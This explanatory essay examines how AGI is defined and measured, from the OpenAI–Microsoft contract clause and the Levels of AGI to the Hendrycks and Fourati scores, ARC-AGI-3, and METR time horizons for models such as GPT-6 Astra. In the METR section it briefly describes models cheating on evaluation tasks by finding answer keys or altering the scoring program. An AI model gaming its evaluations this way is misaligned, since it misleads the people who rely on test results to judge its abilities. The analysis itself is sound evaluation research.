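OpenAI and Microsoft made their contract depend on AGI, a term that is hard to define. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. Until October 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely.

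OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 on a definition of AGI that included a profit requirement. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents that OpenAI had given to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described the profit requirement as an addition to a version of the Charter's definition. It also noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. All of this rests on The Information's account of the documents, since the companies had not published the agreement.

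The reported measure makes little sense as a theory of intelligence, because profits depend on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. A firm with a monopoly on a narrow but popular product might make $100 billion, while a firm that gave away a machine able to do every human job would make nothing. The measure is much more sensible as a contract term, because it would keep OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before OpenAI's systems could at least earn the investors their full return. The companies could still have argued about whether the systems had met it, because the quoted wording refers to the ability to generate the profits, not to profits already earned.

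On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. The announcement did not identify the experts or give the definition they would use.

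In a joint statement in February 2026, also quoted by Willison, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032 but would lose exclusivity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presented the deal mainly as a chance for OpenAI to work with rival cloud companies such as Amazon.

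OpenAI's announcement of the April terms does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, The Verge concluded the same, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. They are probably right, because the payments that would have stopped when the panel verified AGI now have a fixed final year, and the exclusivity that would have lasted until AGI has already ended. But the announcement does not cover the rights to confidential research methods, which could also have ended with AGI under the October terms.

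Both companies had commercial reasons to renegotiate, so the end of the clause doesn't prove that the Charter's definition is useless. Still, with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, they tried leaving the decision to one side, reportedly tried a profit figure, and then tried a panel before settling on calendar dates. OpenAI also seems to give the term less prominence than it used to. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares the 2018 Charter with a new set of principles from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and finds the new principles more concerned with the present.

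### Grades instead of a finish line

An expert panel would have had to answer yes or no. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Legg, proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that uses a series of grades instead. According to Burnell and colleagues, it treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, and requires systems to be both highly capable and highly general. It puts performance and generality on separate axes, as Agüera y Arcas does.

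| Level | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | No AI involved |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one task or a limited set, and a general version, for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Deep Blue, which does badly on Legg and Hutter's formula, is a narrow Virtuoso. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023 and thought no system had yet reached Competent AGI. They judged systems by capability rather than deployment, so a model could reach a high level without earning its developer any money.

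This lets two people agree that a chatbot is general but mediocre without first settling whether to call it AGI. The grades also distinguish stages of progress between the first broadly useful systems and machines that outperform everyone at every task, which a yes-or-no definition reduces to a single step.

The middle grades are harder to reach than they sound. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill being tested, so the comparison group changes with the task. A test of English writing, for example, compares the machine with adults who are fluent in English. Competent AGI would have to match the median accountant at accounts, the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming, which no single person can do. However, it has to reach that standard only on most cognitive tasks, and a single general grade would not show how badly it did the rest.

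Goldfeder and colleagues object that broad, high performance is not feasible with finite resources, because a system that spreads its resources over many tasks will do worse than specialists. This may be true of the best possible performance on each task, but it is less convincing against the Competent level, where a machine could match the median skilled human even if it did worse than every specialist program.

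The framework's main weakness is that it has no agreed set of tests. Until it does, two experts can accept its six levels and still assign the same model to different ones. Someone still has to choose the tasks, recruit people, and measure them and the AI systems under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, wrote in 2026 that there was still no clear way to tell how far AI systems were from matching human abilities. They found that existing benchmarks did not cover the full breadth of human thinking and lacked robust comparisons with people, and they proposed their tests of ten mental abilities to address these problems.

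### One system under each definition

Imagine an AI system that works without supervision and outperforms 95% of professionals at nearly every office task that existed when its developer finished training it. It can read the documents for a job it already knows how to do, but it can't learn an unfamiliar kind of task, however often someone explains it, and it remembers nothing from one job to the next.

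| Definition | How it classes the system | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any task a human can do | Not AGI | People can learn an unfamiliar job, and this system can't |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Probably a low score, with no pass mark | It can't adjust to rewards in unfamiliar environments, even very simple ones |
| Chollet's definition | Highly skilled but not intelligent | It is a frozen skill program, and any intelligence lay in the process that produced it |
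| OpenAI's Charter | AGI, if office work makes up most economically valuable work | The Charter asks for performance and autonomy, not learning |
| The reported $100 billion measure | AGI, if it could earn that much for early investors | The answer depends partly on prices, costs and competitors |
| Levels of AGI | Expert at office work, with a disputable general level | The 95th percentile is above the Expert threshold, but general tasks include learning new skills |

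## Can the distance to AGI be given as a number?

A definition of AGI can settle, at best, whether a system qualifies. Several groups of researchers have also tried to put a number on how far short a system falls. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, an "AGI score" of 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, a score of 57%. On this scale 100% means AGI, so OpenAI appears to have covered 30% of the whole distance in about two and a half years and had 43% left.

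### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They compare the AI with one person, so it doesn't need the combined knowledge of all educated people. They also leave out physical skills and economic value.

To turn the definition into a test, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which nearly all major IQ tests now follow. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. For example, if people who can repeat a list of digits backwards are usually good at mental arithmetic too, both tests may draw on the same ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at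 the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, adapted tasks from human tests to measure each one, and made each ability worth ten points out of a hundred.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
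| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
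| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Seventeen of those points came from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing. Another ten came from sight and hearing, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero because it could not take in images or sound.

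Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A model's stored numbers normally stay fixed after training, so conversations don't change them. Users get round this by giving the model all the relevant material each time, such as the full code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one takes a lot of computing and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. One sample question is about Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

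The score is approximate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also leaves much to the grader's judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could reach different scores. A gap of one or two points between systems therefore means very little.

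The top of the scale is also higher than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve 100% for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, and they say a college degree would not be enough, though Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes 100% as the human level. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus, and some can't keep a beat. They would presumably score below 100%, so a machine could match a typical graduate before it reached 100%.

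In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and nobody seems to have published comparable scores for models released that year. The 57% score therefore describes a model that is well over a year old.

### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. Yet they add up the points for the ten abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. They acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they advise people to report the score for each ability as well as the total.

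Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps their ten scores but changes how to combine them. The replacement for the ordinary average is a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root:

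M(0) = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which is even stricter. As p approaches minus infinity, only the worst score counts.

Two invented systems show the effect. Both score 90% on nine abilities, but on the tenth one scores 10% and the other 0%.

| Kind of average | Tenth ability at 10% | Tenth ability at 0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, p = 1 | 82% | 81% |
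| p = 0.5 | 78% | 73% |
| Geometric, p = 0 | 72% | 0% |
| Harmonic, p = −1 | 50% | 0% |

The two systems have almost the same ordinary average. The second system's geometric mean is zero, because the scores are multiplied together and one of them is zero, so by that measure it has no general intelligence.

Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%, one percentage point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues do.) A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory storage, like the one with amnesia, would have an ordinary average of 90% but score only about 38% on Fourati's measure.

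The strict averages don't handle zeros well, however. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero too, but Fourati reports 16% after replacing every zero with one millionth of the full score, which Fourati describes as a minimal detectable competence. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. With the same test scores, GPT-5's geometric mean would be a little over 30% using a thousandth and about 8% using a billionth.

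Small real improvements have the same effect. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage rises from 0% to 30% while everything else stays the same, and finds a disproportionate gain in the overall score. The geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%, but more than half of that gain would come from the first 1%, which a user might not notice.

Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each ability. GPT-5's score for hearing then drops from 60% to nearly zero, because the model transcribed speech well but got no points for rhythm or for judging music. Fourati concludes that the published scores are probably inflated. Another possible conclusion is that the geometric mean gives almost anyone a low score if abilities are divided finely enough, since almost every person would have a zero somewhere if human ability were divided into a thousand parts.

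Some people would score zero even in broad abilities. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, would have scored zero on the tests of sight and hearing. Her geometric mean would have been zero, and her ordinary average at most 80%. But she earned a university degree and wrote several books, and nobody would call her intelligence narrow. She learned by touch much of what other people learn by sight and hearing. Whether a missing ability severely limits a system therefore depends on whether the system has another way to do the same work, and no formula for combining ten scores can show that.

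Fourati supports the stricter measure by comparing it with two benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 got about 10% and 18%, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% on the stricter measure than to its ordinary average. GPT-4's 7% is close to the roughly 6% it got on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. This support is weak, because the percentages measure different things and comparisons with easier benchmarks would have favoured the ordinary average. Fourati's criticism of the ordinary average is still good, since a total of 81% can hide the complete absence of something important. But the stricter measure depends on choices that are just as hard to justify, and Fourati agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

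### Percentiles and private tests

The Google DeepMind framework from Burnell and colleagues avoids the problem of combining abilities by reporting each one separately. The result is a profile with ten entries, each showing where a system falls in the range of human performance on one faculty.

Eight of the faculties are building blocks:

- Perception is taking in information from the senses, or from text.
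- Generation is producing speech, text or actions.
- Attention is focusing on what matters.
- Learning is acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory is keeping information over time.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking, as when a student realises that she hasn't understood a page.
- Executive functions include planning, switching between ideas and holding back an unhelpful impulse.

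The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system many tasks for each faculty, including some that people find easy. The tasks should stay private, since a model that has already seen the answers may do well without having the ability. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The testers would then give the same tasks to the sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools, and calculate the percentage of them that the system beats.

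Equal access to tools matters because tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search, but if testers remove the search engine, they may learn little about the product people use. Burnell and colleagues don't have a general answer and say testers will have to consider each task separately.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds, at least in principle, because their framework covers what a system can do and ignores how. Suppose an AI assistant writes notes to itself in a file each day and reads them the next morning. If it could answer questions about last week as well as most people can, Burnell and colleagues would have reason to give it a good score for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to see another contortion that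 hides the missing ability.

The framework is still largely a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrated it with three profiles of imaginary systems. They reported large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so developers may have trained their models on them. On 17 March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest to design better tests, and they added executive functions to the list of gaps. Entrants had until 16 April, and Google promised the results for 1 June.

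zxsimon writes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that his two-person team won the contest's track for executive functions. But once a new test exists, the plan still requires someone to give it to a representative sample of adults, and then to do the same for the other nine faculties. No one seems to have published a profile of a real system on all ten, so the framework can't yet show how far any model is from AGI.

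### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI took a more practical approach with its Capabilities Index, launched in 2025. It collected models' existing results on nearly 40 benchmarks, from old sets of school arithmetic problems to much harder recent ones, rather than starting from a theory of the mind or designing new tests.

These results are difficult to compare directly. Few models have attempted every benchmark, and a plain average would favour a model that had attempted only the easy ones. Examiners face a similar problem when students sit different papers, and they can solve it by estimating the difficulty of the papers and the ability of the students at the same time. Epoch AI does this with models and benchmarks. Leaving aside a few technical details, it assumes that:

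expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model with C equal to D should get 50%.
- a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.

A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that together come closest to reproducing all the known results.

The method can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose model A gets 50% on an old test and model B gets 88%. On a newer test, B gets 12% and model C gets 50%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts B 20 points above A, and C another 20 points above B. C is therefore 40 points above A, although the only link between them is B. In practice, many models link the tests, and the method also has to estimate the slopes.

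A ten-point gap has no fixed meaning on this scale, partly because Epoch AI had to choose the size of a point. If it doubled every C and every D and halved every slope, the formula would predict the same test results. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and a version of GPT-5 a score of 150, so ten points is half the gap between those two models. If it had given GPT-5 a score of 170 instead, every gap in the index would be twice as large for the same models.

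A ten-point lead also raises scores by different amounts on different tests. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50%, a model at 150 should score 73% and a model at 160 should score 88%. The first ten points add 23 percentage points to the score and the next ten add 15. With a slope of 0.3, the first ten would add 45. None of these figures measures how much more useful the better model would be to an accountant.

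The index is good for comparing models and tracking the pace of progress because it uses far more evidence than any single benchmark. A model can raise its score substantially only by doing well on several tests that are difficult for other models. But Epoch AI launched the index without a score for humans or a score that would count as AGI. Readers can use it to estimate how much models have improved since 2023, when its data begin, but not how far they are from AGI.

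The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. If every model scored zero on a test of long-term memory, the results would not show which models were more capable, and adding the test would hardly change the index. Models' scores on the index could keep rising for years even if none of them could remember what a user had said the day before.

### Is 57% just over halfway?

57% is "just over halfway" only if it makes sense to add the abilities into one total and each point covers the same distance toward AGI.

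Combining scores for different abilities into one number works fairly well for people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI models also tend to improve on many benchmarks together, so a single index can rank them. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so its average of 57% is a misleading description of its abilities.

The average also depends on how the designers divided the mind into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two abilities. If they had counted them as one and given each of the nine remaining abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. If instead they had merged general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing into one ability called "schooling", it would have scored 47%. Burnell and colleagues treat speed separately because it depends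 partly on hardware and network connections, and without speed GPT-5 would have scored 60%. Psychological research can help in choosing between these lists, but it is based on people and does not show how many points each ability should be worth in a machine.

The weighting within the ten abilities also gives odd results. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, though learning to plan would be much more progress for almost any job. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible choices and say that the score does not directly predict which jobs AI could automate, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it could do 57% of anyone's work.

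Percentiles aren't equal steps either. If human scores on a test follow a bell curve, moving from the 89th percentile to the 99th requires a score gain more than four times as large as moving from the 50th to the 60th. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile stops rising however much it improves.

Even if every point stood for the same amount of ability, the later points might take longer to gain. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, OpenAI would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029. But 23 of those points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4. The 30-point gain came entirely from other abilities, where only 20 points remain.

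One reason to expect this pattern is that developers solve the problems they know how to solve, so those that remain are more likely to be hard. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, named some of the remaining problems in a speech in February 2026. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he said that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make elementary mistakes, and that developers would have to fix this unevenness before they reached AGI. He also wanted systems that could plan over long periods and keep learning after their release, because existing models were "kind of frozen". He put AGI five to eight years away, or between 2031 and 2034.

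Hard problems are sometimes solved suddenly, though. GPT-5's ten missing points for memory storage may all be missing because the model doesn't update itself from experience. If a laboratory found a reliable way to make it do so, the score could rise by most of those ten points in one release, and better memory might help with planning and other abilities too. How soon that happens depends on how hard this one problem is to solve, which the score doesn't measure.

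The pace of research can also change. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis, attributes Google's faster recent progress to AI systems that help develop later ones. If he is right, the rate at which OpenAI gained points between 2023 and 2025 is a poor guide to how long the remaining points will take.

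## Do the latest test results show that AGI has arrived?

OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Huang mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra in his post. He had deleted an earlier post in which he put the number at 300,000.

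The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test that Astra had passed. OpenAI did not officially declare that AGI had arrived, and Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a guess about how people will one day date the period. Brockman went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where, according to the AGI Society, he said he personally thought "we're there". In the same interview, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was unsettled and praised Alan Turing for replacing a vague question about machine intelligence with a definite test.

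Huang had used a specific standard in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang said it already could, adding that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero, R&D World reported. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company.

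Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips, but he could still be right, and Astra's test results were extraordinary.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC puzzles have grown into a series of tests run by the organisation ARC Prize. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, an AI system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal. It has to work out by trial what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on whether the system finishes and how few actions it needs.

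Frontier models scored about 1% six months before Astra's release, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses. The Standard harness is very simple and is the same for every company's model. During the game, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so Astra's hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next.

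ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's memory features and the least reasoning than with the Standard harness and the most reasoning. Using the Standard harness is a bit like playing chess while forgetting the game after every move and relying on a notebook, which might make even a grandmaster lose a lot of games.

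IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that intelligence tests can overestimate or underestimate ability. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to people's unspoken cues, while other test takers do badly only because the procedure is unfamiliar. Astra's 62.7% may be low partly for that reason, because OpenAI built the model to work with its memory features. The 99.9% is probably a better guide to what the whole product can do. But ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness too, which Astra could not yet do reliably.

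ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is close to what Chollet meant by learning efficiently, because every action gives the player some experience of the game. But his definition also counts what a learner knew beforehand, and Astra had been trained on far more text than any of the 500 people had read. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects to current systems on these grounds. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would read less than people do and learn better from it.

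When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra got one. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much human work. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of human intelligence. He was confident that someone would find a trivial task that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

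### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest set, made up of research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a version that Epoch AI had corrected in June 2026. Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum for the test to tell very good models apart.

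Few mathematicians, if any, could match that score. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent concepts and judge whether a half-finished approach is worth another month. A test made of problems with answers that a computer can check leaves most of this out, so a model can answer every question on it and still have a lot to learn about mathematics.

Days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra's role was to put it in a form that a computer could check. People who cite the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI are therefore combining the achievements of two systems.

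A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet. ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games, which makes simple memorisation unlikely. But a developer can still train a model on the published games, or invent thousands of similar ones. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that companies increasingly train systems on benchmarks or on artificial data closely resembling them. Outsiders usually can't tell how much this training raised a particular score. A model does learn something from such practice, but perhaps less than its score suggests.

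### Success half the time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It gives people a large set of tasks, mostly in programming and related work, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

- t is the time a person needs for the task.
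- h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which its chance of success is 50%.
- k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model itself may finish such a task in a few minutes.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates at both 50% and 80% success. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. These values give a k of roughly 0.6. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 18 minutes at 90% and 20 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is unreliable, because METR would need a great many very short tasks to check it, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. Still, anyone who says that this model "can do" a 12-hour task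 is treating a 50% chance of success as enough.

A model that succeeds half the time is sometimes good enough. If a computer can check a proof automatically, the model can try twenty times and keep the attempt that works. Such a model is much less useful when a person has to find the mistakes. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to watch it for three hours.

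Reliability may also be improving more slowly than the headline numbers. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12, while the 80% horizon rose from 49 minutes to 70. These estimates are very uncertain, though, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6 at 50% is 5.3 to 60.6 hours. They also depend on the tasks and testing software. When METR changed both, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although the models themselves had not changed (METR, 2026).

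A model's measured horizon also depends on how the tester counts cheating, such as finding the answer key or altering the program that scores the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, completes 40 honestly, gets 20 more "right" by cheating and fails the rest. It scores 60% if the tester counts cheating as success, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 50% if the tester throws out those 20 attempts. Since the horizon is the length at which success falls to 50%, these tasks would be inside the model's horizon under the first rule, outside it under the second and exactly on it under the third.

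### Work that is hard to mark

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

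Kinniment and colleagues got much worse results from tasks that require judgment. They asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's explanation that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by rewarding them for correct answers, which a computer can identify. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, since it may take years to find out whether the direction was good.

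This jagged profile, which GPT-5 also showed on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, counts heavily against calling the models AGI under the common definition. Even if "any task" means "nearly any task", designing experiments and choosing between ideas are too large a part of skilled work to dismiss as exceptions.

Some evidence also suggests that models do worse in ordinary use than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined figures that Google and OpenAI had published on their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The equivalent task length at OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after Naam allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

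Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Employees also choose which tasks to give the AI, so the companies' figures don't come from a random sample of their work. Naam's adjustment involves some guesswork, but his explanation for the remaining gap is plausible. Testers prefer tasks with a clear pass or fail because they can mark them, and real work is less clear-cut.

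### Performance and intelligence

Some researchers think AGI arrived years before Astra. Agüera y Arcas argued this in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford University. Musser explains their reasoning. Developers train a language model only to predict the next word of a text, but to do that well, the model has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar. For example, a model that can finish a sentence about a glass falling off a table has learned something about glass. Such knowledge lets the model do many things that nobody directly trained it to do.

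Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Language and reasoning are separate in people, since someone with brain damage may lose language and still play chess or compose music, but he argues that language models have no clean division between them. This is a good argument that the models are general, but it is little evidence of how able they are, and most people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know both.

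In 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in Nature that AGI had already arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in the same journal and a longer version on Marcus's website. They say that Chen and colleagues rely heavily on benchmarks and on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Long before today's models existed, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of this test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and the judges' gullibility.

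Their main objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could then do this with photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons understand photography. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

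The news example doesn't quite support the conclusion that no test of performance could establish intelligence, because researchers found the difference between people and models by giving both the same task and watching what they did. The example is a reason to design better tests, especially with uncertain or unfamiliar material. If a machine did an accountant's job as well as an accountant, including in strange situations, its different way of thinking would not matter under the common definition or under OpenAI's Charter.

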